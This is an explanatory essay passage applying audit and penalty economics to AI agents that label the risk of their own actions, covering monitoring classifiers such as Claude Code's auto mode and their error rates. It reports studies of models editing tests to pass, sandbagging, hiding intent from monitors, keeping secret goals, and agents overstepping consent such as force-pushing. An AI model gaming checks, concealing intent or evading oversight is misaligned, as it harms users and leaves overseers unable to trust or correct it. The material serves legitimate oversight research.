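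These figures are getting old. According to CRFB's *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, income with little or no reporting accounts for 47% of the projected tax lost to individuals under-reporting their income in 2022. But the IRS based that projection largely on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the agency has delayed an update due in autumn 2025.

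The gap between 1% and 55% probably overstates the effect of third-party reporting, because a plumber who takes cash differs from a salaried clerk in other ways too, and nobody assigned their kinds of income at random. The Danish experiment has the same limitation, since it randomised audits and not third-party reporting. Still, records can be used to check far more returns than audits can. An authority that audits 1% of returns and doubles its staff still leaves 98% unexamined, whereas a computer can compare every return with the employers' reports, and taxpayers know this when they fill in the form. The employer also has little reason to lie on an employee's behalf, so a false claim usually requires two parties to cooperate.

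Records can verify only the facts they contain. An employer's records show what it paid someone but not whether that person's home office is genuine, so auditors still have to examine home-office claims and others that records don't cover.

### Auditors make mistakes too

The sample-size formula assumes that an auditor who opens a wrongly labelled case will recognise it. But the IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of the income that individuals under-report, even in research audits. For 2014–2016, the errors they found came to $145 billion a year in unpaid individual income tax, which the agency raised to $278 billion to allow for what they had missed. For sole proprietors, the same adjustment raised the figure from $34 billion to $80 billion.

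The adjustment compares examiners who have audited similar returns and estimates what the best of them would have found in all the cases. If every examiner misses a certain kind of evasion, the estimate will leave it out too, and if some examiners see errors where there are none, the estimate could be too high. In one pilot, examiners who specialise in very wealthy taxpayers reviewed the same returns as the usual examiners and generally identified different problems.

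An auditor who overlooks half of the errors needs twice as many checks, or about 2,700 instead of 1,350 for the agent with 20 hidden dangerous actions. This assumes the auditor overlooks errors at random. If there is a kind of error the auditor never recognises, no sample is big enough to reveal it, and a clean result is no evidence that such errors are absent.

GAO reports that the IRS finds it hard to test its adjustment for errors that audits miss, because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. An operator of AI agents, however, can ask several reviewers to judge the same logged actions independently. If two careful reviewers find quite different errors, both are probably missing a lot.

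### Auditing an AI agent

It can be practical to check an agent's label on every action, because software has already logged the commands and a second model can read each one in seconds. Some checks don't even need a model. If an agent labels a command LOW because it supposedly only reads files, a program can compare that label with the operating system's record of which files changed. This record is the equivalent of an employer's wage report, and the check works only if the agent can't edit it. The record also has the same limitation as a wage report, since it can show that a file has disappeared but not whether anyone needed it.

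Even if the second model checks every low-labelled action, people still need to sample the ones it passes, because it will also make mistakes. Suppose it reads all 9,722 low-labelled actions, catches 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and wrongly flags 194 harmless ones. The remaining 9,512 actions include four dangerous ones, and a person would need to check about 5,000 at random for a 95% chance of finding even one. The agent is safer, but its remaining miss rate is harder to measure because so few dangerous actions are left to find.

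Operators can partly get around this by planting actions they already know to be dangerous. If the second model catches all 100 planted actions, the rule of three puts its miss rate for actions of that kind below about 3%. The real mistakes may be harder to spot than the planted ones, for the same reason that fixed tests overstate how well agents rate their own work.

Timing is a more serious problem, because an audit can't bring back a deleted database that has no backup. A random audit before execution would stop only the dangerous actions it selects, so checking 14% of low-labelled actions would prevent about 14% of the damage. The operator therefore has to check every irreversible action before it runs. Random audits afterwards make more sense for reversible actions. A little engineering can make some irreversible actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a week or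 holding outgoing emails for ten minutes.

Auditors must also choose whether to sample single actions or whole sessions. Reading whole sessions makes each command easier to judge in context, but it can require far more reading if the dangerous actions are clustered. Suppose the agent's 10,000 actions come from 217 sessions of about 46 actions each. If the 20 dangerous low-labelled actions are spread over 20 sessions, an auditor needs to read about 29 sessions for a 95% chance of finding one. If a single misunderstanding caused all 20 in the same session, the auditor needs to read about 206 sessions for the same chance. Sampling single actions across all sessions takes about 1,350 checks in either case, and the auditor can still look up the context of each.

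An auditor can learn much more from one mislabelled command than customs can from one mislabelled crate, because copies of the same model tend to repeat the same mistake. The crate reveals something about its importer but little about the thousands of others. If a random check shows that the agent labelled a command that overwrites a shared code repository as MEDIUM, the operator can search every log for the same command, correct all the labels and add a rule that puts it in the top tier from then on. Finding one error in 1,350 checks would achieve little in customs, but it could fix most of the problem with an agent.

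Because the mistakes are shared, an undiscovered one can also cause damage everywhere the model runs, possibly on the same day. A clean sample from last month's model is weak evidence about its replacement, which may make different mistakes, so the operator should draw a new random sample whenever the model changes.

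## What penalties make honest classification pay, and can they bind an AI agent?

Suppose an importer can save $50 in duty by declaring a shipment under the wrong code, and customs catches 1% of such declarations. If being caught costs $1,000, the expected loss is $10, so lying pays. Lying stops paying once being caught costs $5,000, because 1% of $5,000 is $50.

More generally, let *g* be what a lower label saves, *p* the chance that the authority detects it, and *F* what detection costs the actor. A risk-neutral actor, meaning one who cares only about the average outcome, labels honestly when

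*pF* ≥ *g*

*F* includes the duty that the importer still has to pay when caught, so the fine itself would be $4,950. A fine of $151, the average Canadian penalty in the 2017 audit, would deter this lie only if customs caught about one in four false labels.

The economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. He meant this to cover tax evasion and traffic violations as well as murder. In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the same reasoning to tax returns. Their taxpayer chooses how much income to declare, knowing that the authority may check. This is very close to a regulated party choosing its own control tier.

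Under this condition, a larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of detection. A 10% chance of losing $500 deters as well as a 1% chance of losing $5,000, but it requires ten times as many inspections. In theory, the cheapest policy is therefore to inspect rarely and fine as heavily as possible. Kaplow and Shavell reach the same conclusion in their model and credit it to Becker. Regulators seldom go that far, with good reason.

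### Why a bigger fine may not work

The law usually caps the fine. If the maximum fine is twice the value of a shipment, and a false label saves a tenth of that value, the authority must catch at least 5% of false labels to make false labeling unprofitable.

The actor's assets also cap how much a fine can deter. A trader who owns $2,000 loses the same amount whether the fine is $5,000 or $5 million, so at a 1% detection rate the expected loss is only $20. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) summarises the argument of Steven Shavell, one of the economists behind the self-reporting model, that people who cannot pay for all the damage they cause will ignore any liability beyond what they own.

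Compulsory insurance is one remedy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect in environmental liability, and some evidence that requiring insurance improves outcomes. Insurance needs to be compulsory because a firm that could never pay a large claim has no reason to insure against one. It improves the firm's behaviour only if the insurer monitors the firm or charges more for carelessness.

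The simple condition also assumes that the actor knows the right label. Suppose the importer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the more expensive code applies. If customs fines honest mistakes as heavily as lies, the expected fine is a tenth of what it would be if the importer were certain, so being caught has to cost $50,000 before the more expensive code becomes the better choice. Penalizing honest mistakes that heavily leads to over-classification, because the importer will also choose the more expensive code in the nine cases out of ten where the cheaper one is right.

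Fining honest errors weakens the incentive to be honest. If a careful importer still gets 10% of codes wrong and pays the full fine for each, honesty avoids only 90% of the expected fines. Excusing honest errors avoids this problem, but it also rewards importers who avoid finding out whether their codes are right.

Inspectors' mistakes have a similar effect. Let *q*₀ be the share of false labels that an inspection wrongly clears, and *q*₁ the share of true labels that it wrongly condemns. Kaplow and Shavell show that what deters is the difference between the two expected penalties:

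*pF*(1 − *q*₀ − *q*₁) ≥ *g*

If inspectors pass half of the false labels they examine and reject 5% of the true ones, the penalty has to be about $11,100 instead of $5,000. An honest importer then faces an expected penalty of $5.56 per shipment.

The penalty needed to deter a lie also depends on the importer's attitude to risk. If an importer has $10,000 and values money by its logarithm, so that each extra dollar matters less than the one before, a 1% chance of losing about $3,950 is enough to deter the $50 lie. An importer who enjoys risk would need a larger penalty. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe a higher chance of conviction deters more than a harsher punishment. In his kind of model, that pattern implies that offenders enjoy risk, but it could equally mean that people don't think much about punishments they don't expect to receive.

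### A discount for owning up

Someone who has already used a false label might confess if the penalty for confessing were low enough. Kaplow and Shavell set it equal to the expected penalty for staying quiet. In the original example, staying quiet carries a 1% chance of losing $5,000, so its expected cost is $50. If customs lets people confess for $50, confessing costs them no more on average than staying quiet. The offer doesn't tempt anyone else to lie, because a false label still costs $50 on average, with or without a confession.

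In their notation, *s* is the sanction after detection and *r* the sanction after a confession. A person who has broken the rule confesses if *r* ≤ *ps*, and a person deciding whether to break it compares the benefit with the smaller of *r* and *ps*. The authority does best to set *r* = *ps*. If confessing cost only $20, an importer could save $50, confess and keep $30.

How much the authority saves on inspections depends on how common violations are. Suppose 500 of 10,000 shipments carry false labels and customs checks 1%. If all 500 importers confess, customs checks 1% of the other 9,500, so it makes 95 checks instead of 100. Kaplow and Shavell prove that confession always saves some inspections, but the saving is small when violations are rare, and administrative costs can easily use it up. If each check costs $100 and collecting each payment costs $10, each confession saves an average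 of $1 in checks and adds $9.90 in collection costs. The scheme breaks even only when customs checks about 9% of shipments.

An early report can also limit the damage, as when a firm reports a toxic spill in time to contain it. Limiting the damage probably matters more than saving inspections when the case involves dangerous exports or an agent that has just sent a confidential file to the wrong person.

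Kaplow and Shavell also consider acts of differing seriousness, a case closer to a set of control tiers. The authority should inspect most often the people who say they have done nothing harmful, less often those who admit to something minor, and never those who admit to the worst. An importer or agent that chooses the lowest tier is in effect reporting no harm, so the authority should check its labels most often.

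Self-reporting fails if the discount is too small. At a 1% detection rate, the penalty for a firm that confesses has to be 99% below the full penalty. Halving the penalty, as the US export agency does, is enough by itself only for a firm that expects at least a 50% chance of detection. Kaplow and Shavell observed in 1994 that real discounts were often modest even where detection was far from certain. Their model also assumes that everyone has the same chance of detection, but some firms know that theirs is unusually low. Other firms cannot confess because they don't know they have broken a rule, for example not realizing that a chemical they use is on the toxic list.

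The discount for confessing should also depend on the method of enforcement. If police watch a road for speeding, a driver's confession doesn't reduce their work, because they need the same number of officers for everyone else. If they are investigating a known crime, one confession can end the search. In an investigation, the discount should be largest at the start and shrink as evidence accumulates, since each new piece of evidence raises the suspect's chance of being caught.

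### When only one kind of mistake hurts

American officials who write sensitive documents mark them Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, which determines who may read them. Officials may face sanctions for failing to protect a document they marked too low, but marking it too high saves them trouble and carries no penalty. An importer who chooses the higher tier at least has to pay more duty. For the official, *g* is roughly zero, so even a slight fear of a leak is reason enough to choose the higher marking.

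The *Summary Report of Inspectors General Efforts* (2019) from CIGIE, the council of federal agencies' internal watchdogs, brings together reviews by the watchdogs of 13 agencies. The table also includes an audit of records that agencies had withdrawn from public access at the National Archives, as described in the Federation of American Scientists post *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*.

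| Review | Sample | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Energy, 2016 follow-up | 232 documents and emails | No critical errors, such as under-classification; 17 major errors, such as over-classification |
| Defense, 2013 | 220 documents | 23 misclassified or over-classified |
| State, 2013 | 34 documents | 1 over-classified |
| USAID, 2013 | 21 documents | None over-classified |
| National Archives, 2006 | Records withdrawn from public access | 24% of withdrawals clearly inappropriate, 12% questionable |

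The Energy figures are the most useful because the reviewers looked for both kinds of error and found none in the dangerous direction. Some of the 17 major errors were wrong instructions about declassification, so the imbalance is smaller than 17 to zero. The Archives figure is the one people remember, but its auditors examined documents that agencies had pulled back from the public, and those decisions were more likely than most to be wrong. FAS therefore goes too far in treating the figure as representative of the whole government.

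The Defense figure has a different weakness. FAS's *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark* objects that over-classification has no agreed definition, and that the reviewers mostly checked whether officials had followed procedure. A document can follow procedure and still not need to be secret. The reviewers found "discrepancies" in 70% of the documents, but many of these were faulty citations or missing names.

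Under the executive order on classification, an official in doubt should choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified. Agencies can punish wrong markings, and the law allows cash awards for accurate ones, but none of the 13 watchdogs found a case of such a punishment or award. Officials therefore still have more incentive to choose the higher tier, despite the rule.

Some over-classification has causes other than fear of leaks. The State Department document was over-classified because its writer copied the marking from an earlier telegram, and she had not taken the required training. A paragraph also takes the classification level of its most sensitive sentence, so a later writer who quotes a harmless sentence from it may copy the high marking too.

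Over-classification adds to the backlog of records that someone must eventually review, and in the meantime it keeps information from people who could use it. The government was on course to miss a December 2013 deadline, set by the president four years earlier, for releasing its backlog of historically valuable records more than 25 years old.

An AI agent could overload its reviewers much faster. The agent in the earlier example flagged 278 of its 10,000 actions and missed 20 dangerous ones. Suppose its developer retrains it with a penalty only for misses, and it then misses 5 but flags 20% of the harmless actions. Reviewers would receive 2,075 flags, of which 95 (about 1 in 22) would be for dangerous actions. At two minutes per flag, their workload would rise from about 9 hours to 69.

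Penalties favour honest classification when they punish misses and needless reviews in proportion to the harm each does. If a miss is ten times as bad as a needless review, the penalties should be 10 and 1. An agent that puts the chance of danger at *x* then does better to choose HIGH when 10*x* > 1 − *x*, or when *x* is above 1 in 11. With no penalty for needless reviews and no downside to pausing, it would choose HIGH whenever *x* was above zero.

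### Fining someone else

An AI agent is the extreme case of a judgment-proof actor, since it owns nothing. The obvious alternative is to fine the company that developed it or the company that uses it. These companies can change the agent, and their agents take so many actions that rare losses average out, so the risk-neutral condition may fit them better than it fits a small importer.

Courts have not settled how such liability would work. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that legal scholars have suggested product liability for defective design, or unjust enrichment, which lets a court take away profits made unfairly at someone else's expense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) considers a rule that would make companies liable for how they design, deploy and supervise agents. It also warns that holding specialised agents to a higher standard of care could discourage large developers from building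 them.

Making the agent legally responsible would be counterproductive if it shielded the company behind it from liability. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) predicts that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. Some companies are also close to judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* makes this point about AI legal services, where many providers are young firms with little money and contracts that limit what customers can claim.

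Liability for harm is also a poor way to police labels. Most false labels do no damage, so nobody sues over them. A company may not learn that its agent habitually labels deletions MEDIUM until one of them destroys something valuable. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that would instead look at how the developer built the system, including whether it enforces checks before consequential actions. A court could apply this standard without judging a model's output, which few judges or juries have the expertise to do. But a system that pauses for every HIGH label could pass even if its model labels dangerous commands MEDIUM.

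Taking away permissions is quicker. Banks have begun to block outside AI agents from customer accounts, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). A block protects the account whatever the agent's motives, much as an export ban stops a firm that no fine would deter. It may also worry the developer, who loses business. The threat of losing access would change the agent's own behaviour only if the agent knew about it and gave it weight, and a new session usually starts with no memory of the last one.

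### Do threats change what a model does?

Models can respond precisely to explicit incentives. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol chose between two options as the experimenters varied the payoffs. In one setting, the model switched at 0.33, close to the theoretical switching point of 0.35. But this was a game with stated payoffs, which ordinary work rarely has.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tried something closer to a real audit. They gave models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. The agent had to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, so it could pass every test only by cheating. In 60 of each model's 120 runs, a note told the agent that a human auditor would review every file change afterwards.

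| Model | Cheated without the note | Cheated with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The note clearly affected Kimi and GPT-5.6 but had little or no effect on the others. Ozer and Nti had registered a test of its overall effect on five of the models, and the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. They added Kimi and Gemini later. The note said detection was certain but named no penalty, so it set *p* to 1 in the condition and left *F* unspecified. Naming a penalty might have made the note more effective, or it might have shown that these models don't respond to consequences at all.

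A plain instruction reduced cheating far more. Ozer and Nti added a passage telling the agent that the specification takes priority, that it should leave the bad test failing, and that it could report the conflict. Cheating fell to zero across all 280 runs. A customs officer could not expect a leaflet to have the same effect on dishonest importers, who already know the rule and gain by breaking it. The models had apparently cheated because they treated passing the tests as the goal, and they stopped when told otherwise and given an acceptable way to fail.

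### Penalties in training

Developers can penalise the model itself during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses, an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the behaviour that scores better on average more likely. If a developer deducts points for false labels, *g* is the score the model gains by choosing a low label and finishing the task without a pause, and *F* is the deduction. The model doesn't need to think about the penalty or fear it for this to work.

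That includes any behaviour that lowers *p*. A model can avoid the deduction by labelling honestly or by making its false labels harder to detect, and both earn the same score. OpenAI saw a similar problem when it penalised models for expressing bad intentions in their written reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) reports that the models expressed such thoughts less often, but most of the misbehaviour continued and they learned to hide their intent. An agent that had to justify each risk label in writing could learn to write more convincing justifications for the same bad labels.

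Penalties don't always teach a model to conceal its cheating. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the internal states of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it wrote code. These states are the numbers the model computes to produce each word, and it has much less direct control over them than over its written explanations. The team then penalised the model in training whenever the detector found signs of cheating, such as deleting a test. The share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model still produced honest solutions, and the detector remained accurate.

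This is encouraging, but the tasks were short, with at most three rounds of code, and earlier work had shown that models can learn to evade detectors of internal states too. A larger model trained for longer would have more opportunity to learn to evade them.

Jiang and colleagues also compared detectors trained on every attempt to cheat with detectors trained only on successful attempts. Where the model could edit the tests, detectors trained only on successes were nearly useless at recognising attempts in general. Their AUROC, a measure on which random guessing scores 0.5, ranged from 0.13 to 0.65, against 0.96 to 0.998 for detectors trained on all attempts. A developer who penalises false labels only when they lead to damage would likewise leave most of the false labelling in place.

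### Training models to confess

In Ozer and Nti's experiment, the model's reasoning identified the conflict between the test and the specification in 97% of 467 cheating runs, but only 30% of the final reports clearly explained it. A developer who could get the model to report the conflicts identified in its reasoning would have much less cheating to detect by other means.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward a model for reporting its own violations honestly. After answering, the model is prompted for a second output, the confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the score for the main answer, so the model can earn points for admitting that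 it cheated without losing any.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it failed to confess was higher. If the model misbehaved in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its misbehaviour.

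*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that telling the truth is usually an easier way for a model to score well with the confession grader than fooling it. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader. The model then scores better on the task by cheating. In the confession, it could try to fool the grader again with the same 50% chance, or it could point to the line of code where it cheated, which the grader can easily verify. If pointing to the line works more than half of the time, the model scores better by confessing honestly.

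OpenAI tested the argument by using a weak grader for both the main answers and the confessions. The task was to write sentences with a set number of words, and the grader was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the grader got worse at spotting failures in the main answers. During the same training, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted to nearly all of its failures.

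OpenAI's confession training is much more lenient than Kaplow and Shavell's scheme. In that scheme, *r* equals the expected penalty, so nobody gains by breaking the rule and then confessing. OpenAI's model keeps the points it got by cheating and earns more for admitting it. Confession training therefore does not deter cheating, and OpenAI acknowledges that it reveals bad behaviour without preventing it. The developer can use the confessions to find faulty tasks and graders. But if it deducts points for what the model admits, *r* rises and the model again has a reason not to confess.

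Most of the failures to confess came from real confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. This is a serious gap for risk labels, because an agent that has mistaken a live database for a test copy will sincerely report that everything went well. Barak and colleagues add that a model may answer questions honestly and still not mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Their newer training run also seemed to do worse on one test, in which models deliberately gave wrong answers to keep their scores low. The models often admitted to the wrong answers but left out the reason.

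Training a model to admit small errors can also make it more likely to admit hidden goals. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer had been right. They then gave the trained and untrained models long tasks with a second goal, such as sharing a user's location with an outsider, and told them to keep that goal confidential. When questioned afterwards, the untrained model always denied having such a goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely confessed in at most 1% of cases where there was none. It revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

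It also carried out the secret goals as often as before. Those goals came from written instructions, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to reveal what someone told it to hide. That may be easier than revealing a tendency it picked up in training and has never put into words.

Asking for a self-report without any training is much less effective, judging by *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026). In that experiment, the model had to fill in a structured record in the same output as its answer, and the record repeated the answer's account. OpenHands asks for its risk labels in much the same way.

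A confession also comes after the action, which is too late to save a deleted database. A developer could adapt the method by scoring each risk label separately for accuracy and never deducting task points for the pause that a HIGH label causes. That would bring *g* close to zero, so even a small penalty would deter under-classification. Anthropic did roughly the opposite when it penalised Mythos 5 for unnecessary clarifying questions. With *g* at zero, though, the agent has little reason to avoid over-classifying, like the official with the Secret stamp, so the developer has to penalise needless HIGH labels as well.

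## Does a separate classifier do better than the actor itself?

A developer can have a separate classifier, which may be a model or a program, judge each proposed action before it runs, instead of training the agent to label its own actions honestly. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic introduced it in March 2026, and new terminal sessions now start in it on every plan, according to Anthropic's *permission modes* page.

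### How auto mode decides

Many actions never reach the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order of decisions:

1. Fixed lists settle the easy cases. Tools that only read or search run immediately, and the user's own rules can allow or forbid particular commands. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can inspect and reverse them later.
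3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, it gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons through the same material before deciding. The agent learns why its action was blocked and usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over.

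OpenHands acts on the agent's own risk label, but auto mode doesn't show its classifier the agent's opinion. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removes the explanations because the agent could talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by asserting that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. An honest agent's explanation can also mislead the classifier by repeating the agent's misunderstandings. Removing the tool results keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page.

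In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond what the user wanted when its input included the explanations and tool results. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier has less context than the agent. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it. Anthropic has since restored some context from sources other than the agent's account. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, for instance, Claude Code itself checks what work is there and gives the classifier the result.

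### The first error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data and on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help exceeded what the user authorised.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, real overeager actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
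| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces interruptions but lets through more of the dangerous actions. If 10 in every 10,000 calls are dangerous, it prevents about 810 needless blocks and lets through about one additional dangerous action. A needless block usually leads only to a retry, so the tradeoff looks good when the dangerous action would delete a branch, but much less good when it would harm a production database.

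The 17% is uncertain because it represents only about nine actions, and the 95% range is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so it leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Those may be the ones a classifier would also overlook.

The agent had chosen to take all 52 actions, so catching 83% of them is an improvement on letting it act unchecked. This result doesn't show that the classifier beats self-labelling, because nobody asked the agent to rate the risk, and it might have labelled some of the actions HIGH.

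In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, a user might tell the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the code's shared history. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request as permission, although cleaning up need not involve overwriting anything. It can make the same mistake when the user has approved a similar action earlier.

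As of March, Anthropic had found no change to the classifier's instructions that fixed this without doing more harm than good. Under its current documentation, consent must be very specific. Telling the agent "you can force-push" doesn't lift a block, because the user must also name what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch it would overwrite. This should reduce misses, but users who thought they had already given permission will find it annoying.

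Consent accounts for a smaller share of the errors in some other classifiers. *StepGuard* (2026) sorted the errors of a model that checks tool calls. Of the model's 268 misses, 17.5% involved authorisation or privacy boundaries and 19.8% came from overlooking malicious intent. Of its 307 false alarms, 43.6% were harmless uses of sensitive tools.

### Comparing the classifier with people

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve most commands and file changes. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's March figures, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published in August. Most of the prompts were probably for safe commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading them. But many had clearly tired of being asked, since a quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts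 switched off.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands.

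| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

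The gap is far too large to be chance, and the matched commands make the comparison fair in one important respect. But Anthropic was testing its own product and had commercial reasons to want this result. The testers were also working on a stranger's code, so a careless approval could not hurt them. An engineer about to change her own company's payroll database would probably read more carefully. Fatigue may not fully explain the decline over long sessions. Unless the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been hastier to begin with.

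The study also measured only misses, not false alarms. Its commands were clearly dangerous and unrelated to what the tester had asked for, so it did not test the classifier's known weakness with ambiguous consent. The results support replacing habitual clicking with a classifier, but they provide little evidence about whether a classifier should replace a careful expert. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

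Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The share of serious harm would also look lower in auto mode if the safety systems flagged trivial problems more often there.

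### Willison's objections

Simon Willison objected to auto mode from the start. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), he argued that AI-based protection is inherently unpredictable. He wanted agents to run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where fixed rules restrict access to files and the network.

By August, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve every few steps. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) pointed out that a classifier that catches 89% of dangerous commands still lets 11% through, and he asked for more independent confirmation. He was especially sceptical of Anthropic's results on planted instructions. Trajectory Labs, a testing company commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

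We can learn little about the classifier from those results, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own. Even without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded. By the rule of three, seeing no successful attacks in 72 different scenarios is also compatible with a success rate as high as about 4% on new ones.

Willison is right that a sandbox can guarantee things a classifier can't. If the agent has no network connection, it can't send a file to anyone, however badly it misjudges the situation. But fixed limits don't block permitted actions that the user doesn't want, and many useful tasks need access to something outside the sandbox.

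*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs most actions freely in a sandbox and sends requests to go beyond it to a separate agent for review. In an illustration based on internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex continued by a safer route four times and stopped to ask the user three times. In OpenAI's own tests, the reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions. It approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved, so its false-alarm rate was about 0.9% if those users were right.

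### Tests by outsiders

Independent researchers have found much higher error rates, mostly because they chose harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 system-administration tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the extent of the change or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without review. But among the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

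Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their workload, which focuses on ambiguous consent, where the classifier is weakest. A company's true miss rate depends on how clearly its staff give instructions, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of it.

*OSGuard* (2026) tested models as reviewers for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, judged 60.2% of actions correctly overall, but only 43.1% of actions from tasks with added risks.

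*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the widest comparison, testing six existing systems against its own system, Caper. Its premise is that the text of a command often doesn't show what the command will do. For example, `make clean`, the standard command for clearing out old build files, follows instructions stored in the project, so it deletes temporary files in one project but could delete the source code in another.

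Caper checks the command after running it. It saves a copy of the agent's workspace, then runs the command in the workspace with the network disconnected. A separate model receives a short report of what happened, including changed files and attempted connections, and compares it with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and gives the agent the reason.

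Wu and colleagues used two sets of tasks. In the 682 SABER tasks, the obvious way of meeting a reasonable request can cause harm, such as leaking a password. In the other 102, an innocent-looking command also destroys a file. Each of those 102 has a safe twin with the same request and command but harmless code, so blocking a twin is always a false alarm.

| System | Who or what judges | Harm, SABER | Harm, hidden-harm tasks | Safe twins blocked |
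|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nobody | 19.7% | 71.6% | n/a |
| CARE | Fixed rules, then a model if unclear | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | A model reading the request and command | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | A model reading the request and command | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Auto mode | Fixed lists, then a classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | The agent, shown its own file changes | 21.2% | 35.3% | n/a |
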